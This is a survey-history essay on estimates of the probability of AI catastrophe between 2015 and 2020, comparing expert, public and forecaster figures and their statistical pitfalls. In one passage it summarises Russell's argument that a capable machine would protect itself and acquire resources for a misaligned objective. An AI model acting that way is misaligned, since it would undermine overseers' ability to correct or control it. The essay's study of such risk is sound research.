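# Probability estimates of AI catastrophe, 2015 to 2020

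## What a probability of AI catastrophe meant in 2015

A probability of AI catastrophe is an estimate of how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to kill all humans or do comparable and lasting damage to humanity's future. These estimates are judgements, because the event has never happened and there are no past frequencies from which to calculate its probability. Researchers have gathered them in surveys and derived them from formal models, and some individuals have stated their own. Few people published such a figure between January 2015, when a conference in Puerto Rico brought leading AI researchers together with people who worried about the technology, and March 2020, when the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*. Later writers used those figures as a baseline for measuring whether concern had grown, but such a comparison depends on what each figure was an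 estimate of.

Anyone who estimated the probability of AI catastrophe in 2015 did so before AlphaGo and GPT-2. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs of English.

### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

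Long before 2015, Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good both wrote about the possibility that machines might one day take control. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2017) recalls in *Life 3.0* that in the decade before the conference, the subject belonged mostly to a handful of independent thinkers, and mainstream AI researchers often dismissed it as scaremongering. Tegmark is a partisan source, since he co-founded the Future of Life Institute in the spring of 2014 to make research on AI safety respectable. That year he also wrote an opinion piece with Stephen Hawking, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The New York Times and many other American newspapers turned it down, but the Huffington Post put it at the top of its front page, and press coverage of AI safety continued for the rest of the year.

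In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued that a machine far more capable than people would be hard to control, so its makers would have to get its goals right before building it. The book gave supporters and critics a full-length academic treatment of the worry to argue over. By December 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), the book and recent comments by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had led the media to ask whether AI might threaten humanity's existence.

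Many people who built AI systems were not worried. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark in December 2014 that he was 100% sure human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. Tegmark later wrote to ask whether he meant 99%, and Brooks kept his answer at 100%.

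From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) credits the funding and organisational support to the institute, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The scientific committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Russell. Economists, lawyers and entrepreneurs, including Musk, also attended, as did people who had worked on the danger for years, such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The group photograph also shows Ord, as well as Katja Grace and Owain Evans, who later surveyed machine-learning researchers about the risk.

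The organisers admitted no journalists and promised that talks and statements would not circulate without permission. They gave a half-day each to the economics of AI, to whether and when human-level AI would come, to the "intelligence explosion" (a rapid rise to superhuman ability as machines improve machines), and to law and ethics. The programme for the intelligence explosion session, whose speakers included Bostrom and Musk, included a question about what people could do now to "maximize the probability of a positive outcome", but none about how large that probability was.

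The public result was an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute announced on 11 January (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). In the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories recommend more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document listed possible research topics. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by the day of the announcement, and the number later passed 8,000. Musk gave $10 million for research grants on AI safety.

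The letter contains no probability of catastrophe. It does not include the words "risk" or "extinction", and its closest phrase is "potential pitfalls". A signature is poor evidence of what the signatory thought the odds were. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed it, although journalists that year regularly quoted him, along with Ng, as an expert who was not alarmed. The conference's page and Tegmark's account of the meeting contain no probability either. Most of the speakers later posted their slides, but any probability in them would be that speaker's own estimate, not a finding of the conference.

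The organisers could make their case without a probability estimate. Tegmark argued that a modest investment in safety research is justified if the risk is more than negligible, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without believing that their house will probably burn down. On that reasoning, a person who put the danger at 1% and one who put it at 40% could sign the same letter. The argument does not settle how much money to spend, or whether AI deserves more attention than pandemics or nuclear war, because those questions depend on the size of the risk.

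The San Juan conference did produce one number, from a poll on when human-level AI would arrive. AI researchers there named the year by which they gave it at least a 50% chance. Tegmark, one of the organisers, reports a median answer of 2055 and adds that some guessed hundreds of years or more. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* has almost the same passage but gives the median as 2045. Neither version includes the number of people polled or their individual answers, so there is no way to tell which year is wrong. In AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, since updated), the median year for a 50% chance falls between 2035 and 2050 in seven surveys, with a large 2016 survey as the exception. An answer of 2045 is within that range, while 2055 is later than the median in any of the seven. The poll did not cover whether human-level AI would do harm.

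### Reading a figure

To interpret a figure such as "5%", a reader first needs to know which event it refers to. Extinction means the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is also how Ord uses the term in *The Precipice*. It includes extinction, but also cases where civilisation collapses and never recovers, or where people survive but permanently lose control over their future. A person's probability of existential catastrophe can therefore never be lower than their probability of extinction, and it may be much higher.

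The wider category, existential catastrophe, is harder to apply because it requires judging which futures are bad. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave a talk in San Juan that illustrates this. According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 Slate Star Codex essay, Sutton saw a significant chance of human-level AI within the audience's lifetimes. He expected that the machines "will not be under our control" and that conventional humans would inevitably become less important. Bostrom's readers might take this as a description of the catastrophe, but Tegmark remembers Sutton passionately defending such a future as good. Two people could agree with Sutton on every fact about what will happen and still give very different probabilities of existential catastrophe. They would have much less room to differ on extinction, where the only question is whether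 anyone is left alive.

Estimates also differ in whether they assume that advanced AI will arrive. A conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe given that some stated event happens, such as the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the surveys' usual term for advanced AI. An unconditional estimate includes the chance that nobody ever builds such AI. The definition of HLMI varies. In the poll of AI experts that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, which AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* summarises, it meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

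An invented example shows how the two relate. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds HLMI this century, and a 10% chance that HLMI, if it comes this century, leads to catastrophe before the century ends. With the vertical bar standing for "given", the calculation is:

P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe | HLMI) = 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06

The researcher's conditional estimate is 10% and the unconditional one is 6%, but both reflect the same beliefs. If a newspaper printed the first figure one year and the second the next, readers could easily conclude that the researcher had become less worried. The multiplication assumes that AI can cause the catastrophe only after HLMI exists. Anyone who thinks less capable systems could also cause it has to add a term for that possibility.

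Under the same formula, two people can agree on how dangerous HLMI would be and still give different probabilities of catastrophe. Someone who accepts the 10% but gives HLMI only a 20% chance of arriving gets 2%. Brooks was certain that human-level AI would not come in Tegmark's lifetime, which implies zero unconditional risk from such AI over that period, however dangerous he might think it would be. An unconditional figure therefore depends on views about both timelines and safety, and it can rise just because people expect HLMI sooner.

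An estimate also depends on its horizon, the period it covers. A steady risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5% over a hundred years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). But nobody has good grounds to assume a steady rate for AI, because most of the danger would begin only when highly capable systems exist. An attendee in San Juan who expected human-level AI around 2055 could consistently have put the risk near zero over the next twenty years and at 10% over the next hundred. Some survey questions are about the "long-run" effect of HLMI and set no horizon. An answer to one of these is comparable with a figure for "by 2100" only if the respondent thinks the outcome will be clear by then.

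A summary of many people's estimates depends on which average it uses. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five hypothetical respondents answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 15%, mostly because of one person. If that person had answered 20%, the mean would be about 7% and the median would still be 5%. Opinions about AI catastrophe tend to be similarly lopsided, with many low answers and a few very high ones, so means are usually higher than medians. The median is the better guide to what a middling respondent thinks, but it doesn't show the very worried minority, whose answers may be what matters for a decision about precautions.

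Missing answers can shift both the median and the mean, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the respondent who would have answered 0% skips the question and is excluded from the count. The four remaining answers have a median of 7.5% and a mean of 19%.

### The figure already in circulation

The reader of 2015 who wanted a number could find one that was already seven years old. From 17 to 20 July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, and the organisers passed an informal questionnaire around the participants, asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the medians in a report of five pages:

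| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
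| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes together | – | – | 19% |

The 5% for superintelligent AI is a median, unconditional estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100, and does not cover other existential catastrophes. It is about a quarter of the 19% for all causes, but that fraction is only a rough guide, because medians of separate questions need not add up and some of the rows overlap (nuclear wars are also wars). AI ties for the highest estimate with weapons built by molecular nanotechnology (the manufacture of things atom by atom), which suggests how speculative the whole list was.

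AI is also the only risk in the table whose median for a billion deaths equals its median for extinction. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction is a hundred times lower. The respondents seem to have thought superintelligent AI would either do limited harm or kill everyone, with little in between, although the medians alone don't prove that the same people gave both answers.

The report identifies the respondents only as conference participants and gives no count, though an appendix plots the individual answers as dots. Most attendees were not AI researchers. The speakers included Yudkowsky, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and the particle physicist Michelangelo Mangano, and the hazards under discussion ranged from asteroids to engineered diseases. People who attend a conference about global catastrophe probably rate its chances higher than colleagues who don't, which is a reason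 to think the figures are too high. But the attendees may also have examined the facts most closely, while others dismissed the question without thinking. The survey has no comparison group to test either explanation.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out non-responses, and acknowledged that some blanks might have meant zero, the problem noted above with the missing fifth respondent. They also warned that people tend to give a danger more total probability when a questionnaire splits it into separately named parts (unpacking bias), and to judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind (the availability heuristic).

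Readers cannot derive a conditional estimate from the 5%, because the questionnaire had no question about whether superintelligent AI would exist by 2100. If a participant who answered 5% thought such AI had a 50% chance of arriving by then, their answer implied a 10% chance of extinction given its arrival. If they thought it had only a 10% chance of arriving, the same answer implied a 50% chance of extinction given its arrival.

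## Surveys of AI researchers

Few of the people who answered the Oxford questionnaire in 2008 worked on AI. Between 2012 and 2019, three teams surveyed people who built AI systems or wrote about them, and asked them much the same question. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The share they gave to "extremely bad" is an estimate conditional on HLMI, with no time horizon.

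The headline results were 18%, 5% and 2%. The first is a mean and the other two are medians, and the first also comes from a very different set of people, so the decline doesn't establish that concern fell steadily.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, before *Superintelligence* appeared, Müller and Bostrom invited four groups by email to take a survey, which they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In November 2012 they wrote to the 88 participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. They describe these participants as mostly theory-minded and often critical of claims that progress in AI will be easy. They then invited 111 people who had attended two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's.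 Müller and Bostrom had organised one of these conferences and hosted the other. In April 2013 they wrote to the roughly 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers, and in May to the 100 most cited living authors in the field.

They defined HLMI as machine intelligence that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume that it will exist and asked, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" The worst of the five options was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The questionnaire did not define existential catastrophe, so respondents who had not read Bostrom's work had to guess what the term included. The table shows the mean answer in each group.

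| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Extremely bad | On balance bad | Neutral | On balance good | Extremely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% | 17% | 23% | 24% | 17% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% | 12% | 12% | 25% | 28% |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% | 13% | 20% | 30% | 31% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% | 13% | 19% | 40% | 20% |
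| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% | 13% | 17% | 28% | 24% |

Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives a different headline figure, a chance of about one in three that the outcome is bad or extremely bad. This combines the 13% that respondents gave to "on balance bad" with the 18% they gave to "extremely bad". An "on balance bad" outcome is not a catastrophe in any of the senses used here, so more than two fifths of the combined figure is not probability of catastrophe.

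The pooled 18% depends heavily on how many people answered from each group. Weighting each group's mean by its number of answers gives:

(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) ÷ 170 = 17

The published figure is a point higher, and rounding or unanswered questions could account for the difference. The AGI group gave 42% of the answers but accounted for 60% of the total probability assigned to "extremely bad". Without that group, the mean drops to about 12%. The mean would also be about 12% if all four groups had replied at the same rate, because the Greek association, the largest and least worried group, had the lowest response rate. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors together average about 7%.

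Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of people they could reach and thought worth asking. These groups were not a sample of any wider population, so none of the survey's figures is the correct one for "AI experts" in general. The 18% is the average for everyone who replied. The 6% from the Greek association and the 8% from the most cited authors are better guides to what established technical researchers thought, but they too are based on few people. In a group of 29 respondents, one person changing their answer from 0% to 100% would raise the mean by more than three points.

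Müller and Bostrom attributed the gap to a difference between "theoretical" groups (the philosophy and AGI conferences) and "technical" ones. But they also write that the vast majority of AGI participants do technical work, so the label does not fit the group that matters most. A more plausible distinction is that people in the first two groups had chosen to attend a conference about the nature or future of AI. The AGI participants in particular put a combined 52% on the two extreme outcomes, one good and one bad, compared with 28% among the most cited authors. Many of the philosophers doubted that HLMI was near, but as a group they still gave a mean of 18%, which is consistent because the question told them to assume that HLMI would arrive.

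Respondents in the first two groups also knew that Müller and Bostrom were asking, because the invitation carried their names. The letter to the most cited authors gave the title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote in Thessaloniki, refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, and called talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. If other sceptics stayed away for the same reason, the averages are too high.

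To check whether non-respondents differed from respondents, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 people who had not replied, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. Müller and Bostrom compared these three with the earlier respondents only on when they expected HLMI to arrive, and they concede that the sample is too small for confident judgement. The check therefore does not show whether non-respondents were less worried about catastrophe.

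Müller and Bostrom also cite a 1972 poll in which the British AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". A large minority of respondents therefore took the possibility seriously, but because Michie offered words instead of percentages, his poll cannot be used to judge whether researchers had become more or less worried by 2013.

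### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

In a September 2016 article for MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, criticised Bostrom's use of expert surveys. He used a poll of his own to support the headline's claim that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent the poll for him in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers honoured for a long record of significant work. Eighty (41%) replied.

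In the poll's only question, Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Nobody chose the next 10 years. Six people (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

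Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, who had himself answered Etzioni's poll, objected in the same magazine in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main point is that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was alarmed to find himself counted among the unworried. They argue that a danger can be decades away and still deserve attention now, and that by Etzioni's reasoning people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They add that Etzioni could as easily have run the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Bostrom, too, had written that his argument did not assume a big breakthrough was close.

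Dafoe and Russell are right on this point, because an AAAI fellow who expected superintelligence in 2060 and thought it would probably kill everyone would have given the same answer as one who expected it then and thought it would be harmless. The poll does constrain the unconditional estimates of the 20 fellows who answered "never". To be consistent, they must put the risk from superintelligence at zero, although they could still fear less capable systems. The other 60 fellows' answers do not show how large they thought the risk was.

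Dafoe and Russell's evidence is weaker than their title suggests. They point out that more than half of the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a probability of at least 15% that the outcome would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only 29 of those authors had replied, so "more than half" may mean as few as 15 people. The 15% threshold also combines the two outcomes, and the group's mean was 13% for "on balance bad" and 8% for "extremely bad". The statistic shows that many leading researchers saw a real chance of harm, but it is much weaker evidence of how many saw a substantial chance of existential catastrophe.

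Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that claims about the risk of AI should rest on data, but he did not concede the argument. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed and where Dafoe was a research associate, reported that a more detailed analysis by Dafoe and Russell had found that the two surveys had similar results. This comparison concerned when respondents expected advanced AI, the only subject both surveys covered.

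### The 2016 survey

Dafoe already had better data on the disputed question when that exchange took place. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, he and four other researchers had surveyed people who published machine-learning papers, but they did not publish the results until 2017. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports that they contacted 1,634 people, every author they could approach from the 2015 meetings of two leading conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and that 352 (21%) responded.

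This population was better defined than any of the four earlier groups except the list of most cited authors. Anyone who had published at either conference was eligible, and Grace and colleagues did not select people for their interest in the future of AI or their attendance at a particular kind of event. Respondents were mostly academics (82%) and early in their careers, with a median of six years in the field. The results may not apply to AI researchers outside machine learning.

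Grace and colleagues adapted their outcome question from Müller and Bostrom's. They kept the assumption that HLMI will exist, the five options and the reference to the long run, but changed the wording of the worst option to "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also redefined HLMI to mean that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's definition, which required machines to carry out most professions at a typical person's level.

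The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". Each respondent's five answers had to add up to 100%, but these figures add up to 80% because they are medians. The paper includes no mean or quartiles for this question, though it includes quartiles for some others.

A median of 5% means that half of the respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 5% or more and half gave it 5% or less, not that 5% of researchers expect disaster. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 3% of the 2016 respondents, about ten people, put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome at 50% or higher.

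Grace and colleagues also showed some respondents a short argument by Russell that a capable machine will pursue the objective it has, which may not match human values, and will tend to protect itself and acquire resources to achieve it. Seventy per cent thought this pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, though only 5% ranked it among the most important in the field. Sixty-three per cent considered it less valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and about 8% considered it more valuable. Yet nearly half wanted society to give more priority to safety research in general, and only 11% wanted less.

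These views are compatible with assigning a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A researcher might think the danger is real but too distant for useful work today, or doubt that anyone knows how to begin. Assigning a high probability to disaster does not imply support for research either. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) notes that some people may think the situation is hopeless.

### The 2019 survey

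The third team overlapped with the second. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. They collected answers between 16 September and 13 October 2019. A technical error had left questions out of some people's questionnaires, so the team collected answers to a corrected version from 10 to 14 March 2020. In all, 524 people responded, about 20% of those contacted. The 296 respondents reported in the paper's summary are those left for the timeline forecasts after the team removed incomplete or inconsistent answers.

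The team also contacted the 352 respondents from 2016 again. Eighty-four replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to their earlier answers on timelines. The returning group saw the demanding 2016 definition of HLMI, while the new group saw one in which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The two groups did not differ significantly in how good or bad they expected the outcome to be, so Zhang and colleagues pooled their answers to that question, for a total of 373.

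| Outcome for humanity, given HLMI | 2016 median | 2019 median | 2019 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | not given |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | not given |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 2% | 7% |

Subtracting the three published means from 100% leaves 59% for the two good outcomes combined, so these researchers were optimistic on average. Eleven per cent of them gave zero probability to any outcome worse than "on balance good", which Zhang and colleagues suggest could be overconfidence.

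The median for "extremely bad" was lower than in 2016, but the team did not report a test of that difference. They converted each person's five answers into one score, ranging from 2 (certain of "extremely good") to −2 (certain of "extremely bad"). The score rose from 0.52 in 2016 to 0.59 in 2019, but the change was not statistically significant. A test of this kind can easily miss a shift in the worst outcome, because a respondent who moves three percentage points from "extremely bad" to "more or less neutral" changes their score by only 0.06.

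This 2% played no part in the debate before *The Precipice* because the team didn't publish its outcome figures until 2022. Its findings on the ethics and governance of AI had appeared a year earlier, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In March 2020, the available estimates from AI researchers were the 18% and the 5%.

### Comparing 18% with 5%

Those two results are not directly comparable, mainly because Müller and Bostrom published means and Grace and colleagues published medians. The lower figure in 2017 therefore does not show that AI researchers had become much less worried. A minority of very high answers can raise the mean well above the median, as in 2019, when the answers of 373 people had a median of 2% and a mean of 7%. When Grace's team repeated its survey in 2022, the median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, and the mean was 14%.

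The 2016 mean was probably between 5% and the 2022 mean of 14%. Answers of 50% or higher raise a mean strongly, and 9% of respondents gave the worst outcome such a probability in 2022, three times the share in 2016. The estimated range for 2016 is below 18%, but it includes the mean of about 7% for the two technical groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey, who are the closest match to people publishing at machine-learning conferences.

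The difference in population would be enough to produce a gap even if nobody had changed their mind. For example, both teams asked how likely it was that machines far better than people would exist within 30 years of HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the overall medians as 75% in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 50% in 2016. But within the earlier survey, the median was 90% for the AGI participants and 50% for the most cited authors. The technical researchers of 2013 and 2016 therefore gave the same median answer, and the apparent fall of 25 points could come entirely from the absence of the AGI group in 2016.

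The change in the definition of HLMI could have raised or lowered the risk figure. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people are more powerful than machines that match a typical worker in most jobs, which is a reason to fear them more. But they are also likely to arrive later, and a respondent might expect society to have learned how to control them by then. Changing the description of the worst outcome from "existential catastrophe" to "e.g. human extinction" could also have moved the figure in either direction. The old wording covers some futures in which people survive, but extinction is only an example in the new wording, so respondents could include anything they considered about as bad.

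Müller and Bostrom put the raw answers to their survey online, so anyone can calculate the medians for the two technical groups and compare them with the 5%. This comparison would be fairer, but the definitions would still differ, and with only 55 people in those groups, a gap of a few points would mean little.

### Who answered, and what they meant by 5%

Almost four fifths of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2016 did not take part. If researchers who worry about AI were more willing to respond, the 5% figure overstates concern in the field. The team tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague. Grace recalls that it mentioned only progress in the field and an offer of money, so recipients could not easily decide whether to respond based on their opinions about risk.

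The team also looked up public information on 399 people who had not responded, and described their differences from respondents as small. But non-respondents had an average of 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The survey therefore under-represents senior and highly cited researchers. Seniority and citations did not predict when respondents expected HLMI, but the paper has no such test for the outcome question, so there is no way to tell whether this under-representation raised or lowered the 5%.

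People could also drop out after seeing the questions. Grace counted 355 answers to the outcome question (the paper reports 352 respondents) and wrote that three quarters of those who agreed to take the survey had got that far, so about 120 people dropped out earlier. If all of them would have given the worst outcome a lower probability than anyone who stayed, the true median would be the answer a third of the way up when the 355 are ranked from lowest to highest. That answer is at most 5% and may be well below it. Such an extreme case is unlikely, since people abandon questionnaires for many reasons, including boredom.

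Grace later defended the whole series of surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her best evidence comes from the 2023 repeat, in which respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median for extinction or permanent disempowerment as the whole group, 5%. Enthusiasts for AI safety could not have produced that result, which makes a large bias in 2016 less likely. But the defence only partly applies to 2016, when people who quit the survey early could have affected the median. They could hardly have done so in 2023, when about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

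Respondents also may not have meant 5% literally. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) singled out the finding that scientists thought a project they knew well had a 5% chance of causing something near human extinction, but added that this "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something". Few people have practice in telling small probabilities apart. Someone who considers human extinction a remote possibility may type 5 because it looks like a small number, though 5% is one chance in twenty, 50,000 times as likely as one in a million.

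In the *FAQ*, Grace argues that this kind of error is probably not a big problem. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of those answers were failed attempts at tiny numbers. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than those given by respondents who had not, even though careful thought should have corrected a simple slip.

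The main evidence on the other side is an experiment published by Karger and colleagues in 2023. They gave one set of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These respondents gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than those from the usual format. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed this effect only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate. Both replies are fair, but a result that could change this much with the format of the question is a poor basis for precise claims.

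The 2019 answers modestly support Grace's position. Half of those respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 2% or less, so researchers in this field were willing to enter numbers below 5%. They could still have rounded a real belief of 0.1% up to 1% or 2%. The surveys are good evidence that most machine-learning researchers did not dismiss the possibility of catastrophe, but weaker evidence that the typical researcher would still have said 5%, rather than 2% or 0.2%, after thinking carefully about the question.

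Respondents may also have had different disasters in mind. Grace acknowledges in the *FAQ* that it is not entirely clear what people counted as "extremely bad", and that some mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments. If respondents counted extinction as extremely bad, they should have given it no higher a probability than the whole category, so the median for extinction alone in 2016 would be at most 5%. This limit does not apply to existential catastrophe, because a respondent who expected people to live on comfortably under the permanent control of machines could have rated that future "on balance bad" or, like Sutton in San Juan, good.

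## The public, forecasting platforms and a bet

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had both worked on the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. In January 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then a research group at Oxford, published their survey of 2,000 Americans, who answered a similar question. Only 195 of them had a degree in computer science or engineering.

### The American public

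Zhang and Dafoe told respondents that HLMI exists when machines can do almost all of today's economically relevant tasks better than the median person. They then asked respondents to suppose that HLMI could be developed one day and to say how positive or negative they expected its overall long-run impact on humanity to be. Respondents chose one of five outcomes or "I don't know". GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 12% chose the worst option, "extremely bad", which mentioned possible human extinction. Another 22% expected a milder harm, just over a quarter expected a good outcome, including 5% who expected an extremely good one, and 18% said they didn't know.

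The 12% is the share of respondents who chose "extremely bad", whereas the researchers' 5% is a probability. If all 2,000 respondents had thought there was a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome and a 60% chance of a good one, nobody would have had a reason to choose "extremely bad", and the share would have been zero.

If everyone who gave an opinion chose the outcome they considered most likely, anyone who chose "extremely bad" must have given it at least 20%, because the most likely of five outcomes can't have a probability below a fifth. Anyone who chose another option could have given "extremely bad" up to 50%. The public's mean probability, leaving out those who didn't know, could therefore be anywhere between about 3% and 57%. The range would be wider if some people chose a middle option as a compromise, for example because they thought HLMI would turn out either wonderful or terrible.

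Zhang and Dafoe compared the public's 12% with the researchers' mean probability for "extremely bad", which was 9%. The 2016 paper had left out this mean, which is needed to compare the researcher surveys. It is half of Müller and Bostrom's mean of 18%. The closeness of 9% and 12% does not show that researchers and the public agreed.

Zhang and Dafoe compared the two groups using the same score from −2 to 2 as the 2019 survey of researchers, and reported −0.17 for the public and 0.08 for the researchers. The later paper on the 2019 survey gives the same researchers 0.52, which fits their other answers better. Their mean probabilities of 27% for "extremely good" and 9% for "extremely bad" alone contribute 0.36 to the score, and their median for "on balance good" was well above that for "on balance bad". On either figure, the researchers were more hopeful than the public.

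The public also expected HLMI much sooner. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028 and 88% by 2068, so over fifty years a typical respondent's conditional and unconditional estimates would have been close. Although 34% expected HLMI to do harm, only 27% opposed developing it. At least 7% therefore expected harm from a technology they did not oppose, so some "harmful" answers may not have expressed a firm conviction.

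### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers put probabilities on future events. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, started it with the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Users need no expertise in the subject of a question. Each user enters a probability and can revise it later, whereas in a prediction market people buy and sell shares whose price serves as the forecast. When the outcome is known, the site scores each forecast, and these scores form a track record.

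Metaculus combines the forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good track records and then "extremises" the result, moving it further from 50%. For an event that most forecasters consider unlikely, this pushes the figure towards zero.

On 12 November 2017, the site opened a question by the user jzima, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* Aird (2020), a database of existential-risk estimates, lists a median of 1% and a mean of 8% on 3 July 2019 for the probability that no humans will be alive on Earth on 1 January 2100. The mean would be 8% if one forecaster in fourteen entered 99% and the rest entered 1%, or if one in five entered 36% and the rest entered 1%.

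The question covers extinction from any cause, so a forecaster who answered 1% would have to put extinction from AI at 1% or lower to be consistent. The typical Metaculus user was far less worried than the participants in the 2008 Oxford conference, whose median for almost the same event was 19%.

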